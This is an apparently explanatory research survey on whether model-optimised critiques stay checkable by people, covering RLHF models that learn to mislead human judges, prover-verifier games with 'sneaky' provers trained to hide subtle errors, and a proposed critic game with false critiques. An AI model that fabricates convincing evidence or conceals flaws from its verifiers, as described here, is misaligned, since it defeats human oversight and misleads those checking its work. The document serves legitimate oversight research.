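The best-known evidence of a difference between model judges and people comes from models that defended their own answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually rewards a model using an automated prediction of human approval. For the questions, they tried two such predictors, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' choices between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

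People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes and access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run the program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, learned from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
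| Questions, learned from chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, while approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

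Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs then rose much less. But the arguments for answers became unconvincing, and people often chose "unsure", because the reward didn't depend on the argument. Similarly, a reward for downstream improvement depends on a critique only through its result. This experiment suggests that critiques trained with such a reward need not become deceptive, but may not become useful to people either.

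The main result is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and attributed much of the effect to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they no longer found evidence for the original claim.

In the original paper, Wen and colleagues list the question and answer options as the question-answering model's inputs during reinforcement learning. They don't list the passage as an input for either that model or the verdict-based reward model. Without the passage, the question-answering model can only invent its quotes, and the reward model can't tell invented quotes from real ones. The fabricated evidence may therefore be due more to the missing passage than to human feedback itself.

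The re-examination also has limits. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human experiments, and they describe their own evidence as "not comprehensive". They think the reported effects are probably much inflated but still consider the underlying risk plausible. Their work leaves in place the original study's finding that readers who had the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were fluent and consistent. It casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces such arguments.

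More recent human evidence is limited. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a small trial in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and then rated the paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could mean that the critique anchored their judgement, a concern raised in the paper. But the trial used only one submission and had no comparison group without the critique, so the range could equally reflect the choice of people. A 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues is more informative. Justifications that greatly helped models had no measurable benefit for undergraduates, although those texts defended answers instead of criticising them.

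### Which hypothesis can each design test?

The designs differ in what was optimised, who judged the result and what the judges had to do.

| Study | Optimised text and source of the reward | Judges and measurement | What the design can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Critiques, trained on a model's preferences between answers (RCO) or critiques (DPCO) | People, preference | Whether people like the critiques that help a model |
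| Khan and colleagues | Debate arguments, selected by a model | People and models, accuracy | Whether people can use arguments selected for a model |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Debate arguments, trained through self-play | Models, accuracy | Transfer between models only |
| Wen and colleagues | Answers with arguments, and programs, trained on imitations of human approval | People, accuracy | Whether approval separates from correctness |

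Only Yu and colleagues optimised critiques for a reviser, and they measured preference. Their results suggest that such critiques don't soon become repellent to people, but can't show whether they become less legible. Wen and colleagues could detect a loss of legibility, but their reward imitated people's approval, so they didn't test what happens when a text is optimised to be useful to a model. McAleese and colleagues also had people compare critiques, but they trained their critic partly on human ratings.

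A direct test would collect critiques from a critic at several points during its training on downstream improvement. People would read the critiques from each point, some of them false, and decide within a fixed time which claims were right. If their accuracy rose along with the reviser's gains, that would support transfer. If it levelled off or fell while the gains continued, training would be making the critiques more useful to the reviser but no easier for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues tracked people's accuracy through training in this way with their 45-second checks, but people were judging solutions to mathematics problems, not critiques.

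## How does a prover-verifier game train for legibility?

Kirchner and colleagues trained the writer of those solutions in a prover-verifier game. Anil, Zhang and colleagues first tried this idea on small neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Their verifier was rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", even when the correct answer was "no". In one task, the question was about the colour of a plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier still never answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no". A verifier trained alongside a prover that always cooperated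 accepted every false claim in the same test.

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models. Their prover writes a step-by-step solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. The verifier reads both and returns a score, called convincingness, which should be higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain the prover.

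### Completeness and soundness

Write x for a problem and π(x) for the solution that the prover π gives. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the solution z ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier's score v(x, z) lies between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). A prover is checkable by a verifier if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
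- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the class H and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness means that the prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that no prover in H can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues limit H to models of the same kind as the prover, rather than including every conceivable opponent, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training.

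Real models will not meet either condition perfectly, so the experiments use looser versions. The prover should usually be correct, and the verifier should accept most of the prover's correct solutions and reject most incorrect solutions that limited training can produce.

The function correct(x, z) checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistaken step counts as correct. Soundness does not require the verifier to reject such a solution.

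In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object to the definition of completeness because it mixes correctness with ease of checking. A model may get some problems wrong and still give easily checked solutions to the ones it gets right. Their version requires only that the verifier accept every correct solution the prover gives, and they treat correctness as a separate goal.

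### Helpful and sneaky roles

In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover always argues for "yes", so it helps the verifier when the answer is yes and deceives it when the answer is no. Kirchner and colleagues split these jobs between a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover, which should write convincing but wrong ones. One language model plays both roles, depending on its instructions. For the sneaky role, the researchers ask the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and tell it not to point the flaw out.

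OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem that asks for the age of Shawna's father. He is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. A helpful solution multiplies 3 by 3 to get 9, then 9 by 5 to get 45. In the first round of training, the sneaky prover followed the same steps but gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in this later version is correct, so to catch the error, a reader has to go back to the problem and see that Shawna is three times Aliya's age, not five.

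### Why the verifier moves first

The outcome of a prover-verifier game can depend on which player commits to a strategy first. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first, anticipating the follower's best response. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower is playing its best response to the leader's strategy, and the leader could not do better by choosing another strategy, given how the follower would respond to it.

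Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders of play. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to its messages. Any information in the messages then helps the verifier spot false claims, so the prover does best to send uninformative ones. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" half the time and the prover's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". With uninformative messages, p is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when it is correct and 0.1 when it is not, the average loss rises to 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much material that people can't tell what is true.

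If the verifier first commits to accepting only what it can check, the prover will give it checkable proofs of true claims, because nothing else earns the prover any reward. The verifier also has to commit before it sees the problem. Otherwise it could pick "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right for that problem, and ignore the prover.

When both players commit at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover and a prover that has no reason to send anything useful. Only two of the eight orders of play avoid all these failures, and in both the verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem.

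### What Theorem 1 proves and assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result for their game with helpful and sneaky roles. The verifier loses whenever its score differs from correct(x, z), on an equal mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score v and on q, which is 1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 otherwise. The reward must meet two conditions:

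- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one earns more.

Theorem 1 states that a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

In one direction, suppose both properties hold. Then the verifier makes no errors, and the helpful prover already gets the highest reward. The verifier rejects any wrong solution the sneaky prover writes, and a right solution would get that prover an even lower reward, so no player gains by changing strategy.

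In the other direction, suppose the players are at an equilibrium, where the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could gain by solving it. If the verifier rejected one of the helpful prover's correct solutions, its loss would not be zero. If a wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could gain by writing it. Each case contradicts the equilibrium, so completeness and soundness must hold.

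The proof relies on strong assumptions. The prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, so it will find any wrong solution that would fool the verifier, while a trained language model might not. Every problem must have at least one right and one wrong solution. The verifier must also be able to judge every solution perfectly, as Kim and Lee state in their proof of a related theorem.

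That last assumption limits what the theorem shows about legibility. A verifier could meet both conditions by solving the problem itself and comparing the final answer, without reading the explanation. The proof doesn't require the verifier to be weaker than the prover, and it doesn't include a human reader. Any pressure towards clear writing has to come from using a small verifier in practice, which needs the steps because it can't find the answer alone.

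Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the guarantee for Anil and colleagues' game depends on restrictions on the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, reaching the equilibrium is in some cases neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a valid proof system, even though one exists. Hammond and Adam-Day regard Kirchner and colleagues' game as using the same protocol. Their result is another reason not to extend Theorem 1 to imperfect verifiers, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which makes its own assumptions.

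Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the gap themselves. They have no guarantee that training finds an equilibrium and aim only for an approximate, local one.

### One round of training

The researchers expanded GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, with 100,000 synthetic examples. They split the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover. Each round then proceeds as follows:

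1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers right and wrong. In round 0, all of them come from the starting prover.
2. They train the verifier on these solutions, beginning again from its original weights.
3. They freeze the verifier and train the prover, also from its original weights. The prover receives a random role for each problem, writes a batch of solutions, and earns a reward based on the verifier's scores and the answer key.
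4. In the main experiment, they stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
5. They add solutions from the new prover to the mixture for the next round.

Both models start afresh each round, so only the solutions carry over. The next verifier trains on the tricks that fooled the last one, labeled "wrong", so the sneaky prover has to look for another.

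The verifier learns from comparisons. For a right solution z₊ and a wrong solution z₋ to the same problem, its loss is essentially

−ln σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

V is the verifier's raw score, which can be any number. The loss is 0.13 if the right solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the wrong one scores 2 points higher. This comparison depends only on the difference between the scores, so a small penalty on V² keeps them near zero.

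This procedure follows the theory only loosely, because the verifier learns from solutions that earlier provers wrote, whereas a leader in a Stackelberg game anticipates the follower's response.

Even so, the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack it, using three different rewards, and the provers needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured in pretraining computation, no attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. The researchers describe these attacks as far from complete, so the results show that soundness increased but don't establish that the verifier is safe against every prover of the same kind.

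### The signed relative convincingness reward

The reward that worked best for the prover is called signed relative convincingness. For each batch of solutions to one problem, the researchers subtract the mean score from every score. With V′ for the centred score, the reward is

R = a · V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise

where a is +1 if the solution fits the role and −1 if it doesn't.

Take a batch of three solutions from the helpful prover, with centred scores of +2 (correct), +1 (incorrect) and −3 (correct):

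- The correct solution at +2 is above average and fits the role, so it earns +2.
- The incorrect solution at +1 is above average but doesn't fit the role, so the sign flips and it earns −1.
- The correct solution at −3 is below average, so it earns −1 even though it is right.

The helpful prover's solutions must therefore convince the verifier as well as be correct. In this example, a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than the rest of the batch is discouraged as strongly as a wrong one. If the sneaky prover had produced the same three solutions, they would have earned −2, +1 and −1, and training would have favoured the convincing wrong solution.

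The flat −1 breaks the first condition of Theorem 1. An incorrect solution from the helpful prover with a centred score of +0.5 earns −0.5, which is more than a correct solution with a centred score of −3 earns. Kirchner and colleagues accept this because prioritising convincingness over fitting the role helped training in practice.

### Two rewards that did worse

The correctness-gated convincingness reward is closer to the theory. A solution that fits the role earns the verifier's raw score, and any other solution earns a constant below almost all scores. The researchers set this constant to −2. The table shows the rewards for the same three solutions, treating their centred scores as raw scores and using a constant of −4 so that it is below all of them.

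| Solution and score | Signed relative, helpful | Signed relative, sneaky | Correctness-gated, helpful | Correctness-gated, sneaky | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, +2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −4 | +2 |
| Incorrect, +1 | −1 | +1 | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct, −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 |

Under the correctness-gated reward, any wrong solution earns the sneaky prover more than any right one, so it can quickly increase its reward by being wrong, whether or not its solutions are convincing. In the experiment, its accuracy fell quickly while its convincingness rose slowly. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3, although it should rise steadily if the verifier is learning.

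Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles. If nearly all solutions in one style are right and nearly all in the other are wrong, the verifier can do well by recognising the style, without learning to check mathematics. To test how different the styles were, they trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. With the correctness-gated reward, it could easily tell them apart throughout training. With the signed relative reward, it could tell them apart by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing in the last. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they acknowledge that the correctness-gated reward might have worked with better settings. They did not test the solutions produced with that reward on people.

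Another variant assigns no roles and rewards the prover with the verifier's score, whether its solution is right or wrong. The researchers call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. In each round, the prover eventually produced solutions that scored well but were mostly wrong. The researchers ended the round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data.

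The verifier did learn from this. The prover's accuracy generally took more steps to collapse in later rounds, although robustness to attacks with the two other rewards improved only some of the time. In a pilot study that they consider potentially flawed, Kirchner and colleagues found no significant change in people's accuracy over three rounds. They conclude that they lack the evidence to say that this method improves legibility, but they haven't shown that it doesn't.

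Of the three rewards, the one for convincingness alone is closest to how a critic is usually trained against a judge that grades critiques directly. The main difference is that this verifier is trained on the texts that fooled it, while the judge usually stays the same.

### Tests on people

For the main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, leaving out four whose answers were no better than chance. During the 45-second checks, contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether their judgements were right. The researchers assigned solutions at random, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones from each model, and limited each person to four hours to keep learning and fatigue from affecting the results.

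OpenAI reports that training for correctness alone nearly doubled the contractors' errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, which are also the problems where people most need to be able to check its answers.

The game reversed this trend. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been with the starting model, although the prover now solved considerably more problems. The game therefore preserved, but did not improve, the legibility of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics.

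The wrong solutions in the experiment were the helpful prover's own mistakes, not attempts to deceive, so it tests whether people can catch honest errors and provides little evidence about soundness for human readers. The comparison with correctness-only training also depends on when that training stops. Kirchner and colleagues note that an earlier version of the correctness-only model would have been less accurate but more legible, and that they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

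Other claims about people rest on an earlier pilot study with 10 contractors and a limit of one minute. Contractors judged the solutions in the order of the training rounds over the course of a month, so practice or fatigue could look like an effect of training. Three results come only from this pilot:

- Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed.
- Their accuracy did not change significantly when the prover trained on convincingness alone.
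- The helpful prover's solutions were hard for them to judge when the verifier was as large as the prover.

Practice probably doesn't explain why people became less accurate on sneaky solutions, since it would normally make them better at spotting errors, but fatigue might. When GPT-4 rated the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This fits the idea that the sneaky prover learned to confine its error to one place. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train critics.

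### How weak should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured in pretraining computation. Training behaved similarly for verifiers from about 1/1000 to 1/63 of the prover's size.

When the verifier was 10⁻⁴ the size of the prover, training became unstable, and the prover was weak and hard to follow. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, it wrote at length about defining useful concepts and notations, then answered "385 dollars". When the two models were the same size, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

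The researchers offer a possible reason for each failure. A verifier that is too small may be unable to check the solution at all, so it may approve any text that sounds like mathematics. When the verifier is as capable as the sneaky prover and closely related to it, the prover may be able to predict the verifier's mistakes. A large verifier may also need less explanation, though they don't test this. They can't rule out poor settings as the cause, since they tuned the mixture of solutions from earlier rounds only for a verifier at 10⁻³.

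It is unclear where a person would fall on this scale. A contractor with 45 seconds and no paper may resemble a small verifier in some ways, but people and models make different mistakes. The range was found for this pair of models, so it can't serve as a rule for choosing a stand-in for a human reader.

### The legibility tax

According to Kim and Lee's summary of the results, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. Together, these figures would mean the starting model solved about 40%.

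Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax, citing *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), a blog post by one of their co-authors. Leike's term there is the broader "performance tax", meaning the performance a more aligned model loses compared with an unaligned one. He suggests measuring it by how much extra computation the aligned model would need when used to make up the difference. Kirchner and colleagues measure only accuracy, so it isn't known how far extra attempts or longer reasoning would close the 20-point gap.

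Part of the legibility tax may come from how the game was set up. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover, which is trained to give wrong answers.

Kirchner and colleagues also point out that they conflated legible reasoning with legible justification. The prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Trying several approaches or using shorthand may help a model find the answer, but here either can lower the verifier's score. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its work into a clear explanation, and Kim and Lee later built a game around such a translator. The measured tax may therefore overstate how much accuracy people must give up to get a solution they can check.

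### Reproductions and remaining limits

Kim and Lee also reproduced the ordinary game with small open models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the starting model solved 9.6%, the model trained for correctness solved 57.0%, and the helpful prover solved 22.3%. The helpful prover's accuracy gain was only about 27% of the gain from training for correctness, compared with about half in the original experiment.

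Kim and Lee's results are not exactly comparable with those of Kirchner and colleagues. Training was too slow at first, so Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the right answer and rescaled the verifier's scores. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, verifier loss and set of instructions. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score. Their verifier has about a fifth of the prover's parameters, so the two models may be closer in capability than any pair that worked well for Kirchner and colleagues. The reproduction supports the claim that there is a legibility tax but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size. Kim and Lee did not test people, so they could not confirm the gain in legibility.

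Hammond and Adam-Day tried several related games on programming problems. Their provers, based on GPT-4o, had to help a verifier based on the smaller GPT-4o-mini decide whether a program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. In the initial comparison, every game made the verifier modestly more accurate than one trained alone, by around 11% for the best two games. Those two let the verifier and prover exchange several messages, unlike Kirchner and colleagues' game. But when Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method to stop the verifier from rejecting too many programs, the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate, so it is uncertain how much the exchange with a prover contributed to the initial gains. Hammond and Adam-Day did not test people either.

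The human evidence from Kirchner and colleagues comes from one set of grade-school problems, which they describe as relatively easy, with fairly standardized solutions. Their starting model had already seen some of the training problems and other human-written mathematics, but a repeat without this preparation showed similar training dynamics. They did not test whether the clearer style would carry over to other subjects.

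The game also depends on known answers. The verifier learns from them which solutions are right, and they are also used to check whether a solution fits the prover's role when calculating its reward. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect, and they leave training with few or no known answers to future work.

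## Can the prover-verifier game be applied to critiques?

The game's rules allow the prover to write critiques instead of solutions, and the verifier would then score those critiques. No published study appears to have trained helpful and sneaky critics alongside a verifier that learns from the critiques that fooled it, and then tested people on the resulting critiques.

The game described below combines published parts but remains untested as a whole. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic to convince a weaker judge but kept the judge fixed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a critic against a model that writes errors, but rewarded the critic only for its verdicts. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, asked experts to rule on disputed critiques but did not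 train the critics.

### Rules for the critic's game

The helpful critic must name real flaws, or say that there are none if the answer is correct. The sneaky critic must allege flaws that don't exist or say that a faulty answer is correct. A small verifier reads the task, the answer and the critique, and scores how likely the critique is to be right.

Write x for the task, y for the answer and κ(x, y) for the critique that the critic κ writes. Let true(x, y, c) be 1 if the critique c is right and 0 if it is not. The two conditions then become:

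- **Completeness:** for every task x and answer y, true(x, y, κ(x, y)) = 1 and v(x, y, κ(x, y)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every critic κ′ in the class H, every x and every y, if true(x, y, κ′(x, y)) = 0, then v(x, y, κ′(x, y)) = 0.

The score v now applies to the critique instead of the answer. When the verifier accepts a critique that names a serious flaw, the overseer should reject the answer.

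Theorem 1 applies to critiques if we treat the task and answer together as the "problem" and the critique as the "solution". Its assumptions still apply, including that of a verifier that can judge every critique perfectly. In grade-school mathematics, perfect judgement meant recognising a correct final answer, but for code the verifier would have to recognise when a program has no flaws.

### One round with an inserted bug

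Suppose developers have a version of the file-opening function that they believe to be correct, and they insert a bug by changing one line:

```python
# original
if os.path.commonpath([full, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":

# with the inserted bug
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
```

They now have two versions and a record of the difference. One round of the game could go as follows:

1. The developers collect critiques of both versions, half of them true and half false, and train the verifier to score the true ones higher.
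2. They freeze the verifier and give the critic a random role for each function. In the sneaky role, the critic also learns where the bug is, so that it does not have to find the bug to know what to avoid. Kim and Lee use a similar shortcut.
3. The critic writes a batch of critiques and earns the signed relative convincingness reward for each.
4. The new critiques join the verifier's training data for the next round.

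The table shows a batch about the faulty version, with invented scores. The mean score is 1.

| Critique | Score | Centred score | Reward, helpful | Reward, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prefix collision and gives /safedir_old/payroll.txt as an example | 3 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Alleges directory traversal | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| "Prefix collision in the containment check; use commonpath" | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
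| Finds no flaws | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The compressed critique in the third row is true, but this verifier could not confirm it, so training discourages it. In the sneaky role, the critic learns to claim falsely that the function allows directory traversal. The next verifier is trained on those critiques, labeled "false", and to reject them it has to detect that the function removes ".." before the comparison.

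The verifier needs both the correct and the faulty version of the function. With only faulty code, it could score well by accepting every complaint. Half of the true critiques should be complaints and half should be clearances, which say the code is correct, and the false critiques need the same split. Otherwise the verifier could learn which type of critique to accept without reading the code, much as differences in style may have let the verifier in the original game avoid checking the mathematics.

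### Alleging a flaw and denying one

Marro and colleagues define a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is evidence that lets a verifier check the claim. For an alleged error, the witness could be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines. The verifier has a limited budget and needs to look at only a small part of the answer. A witness that holds up shows that the answer is wrong, but if no critic produces one, that shows only that the attempts to refute the answer have failed.

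The path /safedir_old/payroll.txt is a complete witness to the flaw in the faulty function. No single path can prove "no flaws", which is a claim about every path that anyone could supply. Even the original version has a flaw, because abspath does not follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A link inside /safedir can therefore still open a file outside it. If developers had labelled "no flaws" as true for that version, they would have trained the verifier on a wrong label.

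Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how much checking a claim needs when the person who checks it can make mistakes. In their protocol, a person reviews one fixed claim from a language model. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries the check out. A single failed check leads to rejection. The claim's evidence value starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, where

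q̄ = 1 − h(1 − q)

Here h is the smallest chance that the person carries out the check correctly, and q is the largest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses.

The main example is the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the reviewer checks one at random each time, a false claim can pass each check with a probability of up to 0.99. With h at 0.9 and δ at 0.05, q̄ is 0.991, and the reviewer needs 332 passed checks.

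The same formula gives a very different result for the claim that a function has a flaw. If no false claim can survive a correct check of its witness, q is 0 and q̄ is 0.1, so two passed checks are enough (0.1² = 0.01). Another person should probably do the second check, because h has to remain at 0.9 even if the first reader made a mistake.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the model always responds adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is hⁿ. With h = 0.9, that is 0.81 for the witness, which takes two checks, and practically zero for the schedule, which takes 332. The schedule has a finite list of requirements, but "this function has no flaws" is a claim about how a program behaves on every input, and Zhang and colleagues place such claims outside their guarantees.

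One way around the problem is to have the critic either allege a flaw or stay silent, and to have the verifier score only allegations, so that it never has to confirm that code has no flaws. Silence would need a penalty when the code contains a known bug, because otherwise the helpful critic could avoid all risk by never alleging a flaw. The overseer would also have to read silence as "this critic found nothing". How strongly that suggests the code is correct would depend on the critic's record of finding bugs.

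### Labels for single criticisms

The original game needs only an answer key to decide which solutions are right, but few datasets have labels for individual criticisms. *Critique to Verify* (2025) notes that a label of "correct" or "wrong" doesn't give a model the reason a solution is wrong, and that critiques that name the error often have to come from powerful commercial models, which makes them expensive.

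Downstream improvement is a poor substitute because it can reward a critique for a repair the critique did not cause. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if it leads to a correct revision and passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

Inserting a bug into each program, as contractors also did for CriticGPT's training, provides a label for one criticism per program. A critique that names the inserted bug is true. But the label doesn't cover any other criticism, so a critic that reported the symbolic-link problem would be penalized as much as one that invented a flaw.

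When a critique gives a failing input, another automatic test is to run both versions on it and compare the results. This would confirm the critique with /safedir_old/payroll.txt, but it would still miss the symbolic link, because both versions open the file. It also tests only the input, not the explanation, so a critic could give the right path but blame directory traversal, and the overseer would again reject the function for the wrong reason.

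True complaints can also be trivial. "The function gives no message when it refuses a file" is correct and takes seconds to check, so a reward for true, convincing complaints would favour it over a subtle security flaw. Marro and colleagues count a critique as successful only if at least one material error holds up, and they record complaints purely about style separately. Judges may also reject a critique for making too many claims, though no critic in their experiment did this. In the game, developers could require every witness to show that the program fails its stated task. That would exclude complaints about style, and also some legitimate concerns about code that works today but is hard to maintain.

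### Critics that play against an opponent

Kirchner and colleagues suggest a more limited use of the game, in which critics train on the sneaky prover's solutions. The critic's opponent would then write faulty answers instead of faulty critiques. This could teach the critic to find subtle errors, but would give it no reason to explain them in a way that a weaker reader can check.

Chen and colleagues built a system of this kind, called SPC for "self-play critic". They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, one as a "sneaky generator" and the other as a critic. The generator takes one correct step of a mathematical solution and rewrites it with an error. The critic reads the solution up to and including that step, writes a short analysis and decides whether the step is right. If the critic catches the error, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses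 the error, the rewards are reversed. The critic also judges unaltered steps, so it can't win by calling every step wrong.

To confirm that an altered step was wrong, the researchers had another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They kept the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeeded and none from the altered step did. This labels a single step without human annotation, but it measures damage to the result and doesn't identify the error.

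On steps from ProcessBench, the critic's average accuracy on correct and erroneous steps rose from 70.8% before the game to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. The gains were uneven on PRM800K, a set of steps with human labels. After the first round, the critic was more inclined to call steps wrong. It caught 86.1% of the errors, up from 74.2%, but accepted only 59.4% of the correct steps, down from 67.8%. After the second round, it caught 76.9% of the errors and accepted 74.8% of the correct steps.

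The second round worked only after Chen and colleagues changed the generator's opponent. The round-one generator beat the round-one critic in only 13.2% of games, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy to 72.0%. The researchers then matched the generator with the earlier critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time, and used those games instead. A game between helpful and sneaky critics could have the same problem if one side became much stronger.

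SPC rewards the verdict, so a critique gets the same reward whether its explanation is right or wrong. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and requires no critique. A generator corrupts correct steps, and its opponent only predicts whether each step is correct.

### Critics that have to convince a judge

Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the prover's role. They trained one model both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Because the critic was always rewarded for votes against the solution, its task was helpful when the solution was wrong and sneaky when it was right.

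In early experiments the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost all problems because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues note that such limits can also stop a critic from explaining clearly. With the limits, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than when it read solutions without a critique. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward.

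The paper also describes concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. A prover-verifier game might counter both problems, because the next verifier would train on the long or spurious critiques that had won. Nobody has shown that this works for critiques. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train a critic to lead the judge to the true verdict, but the critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change.

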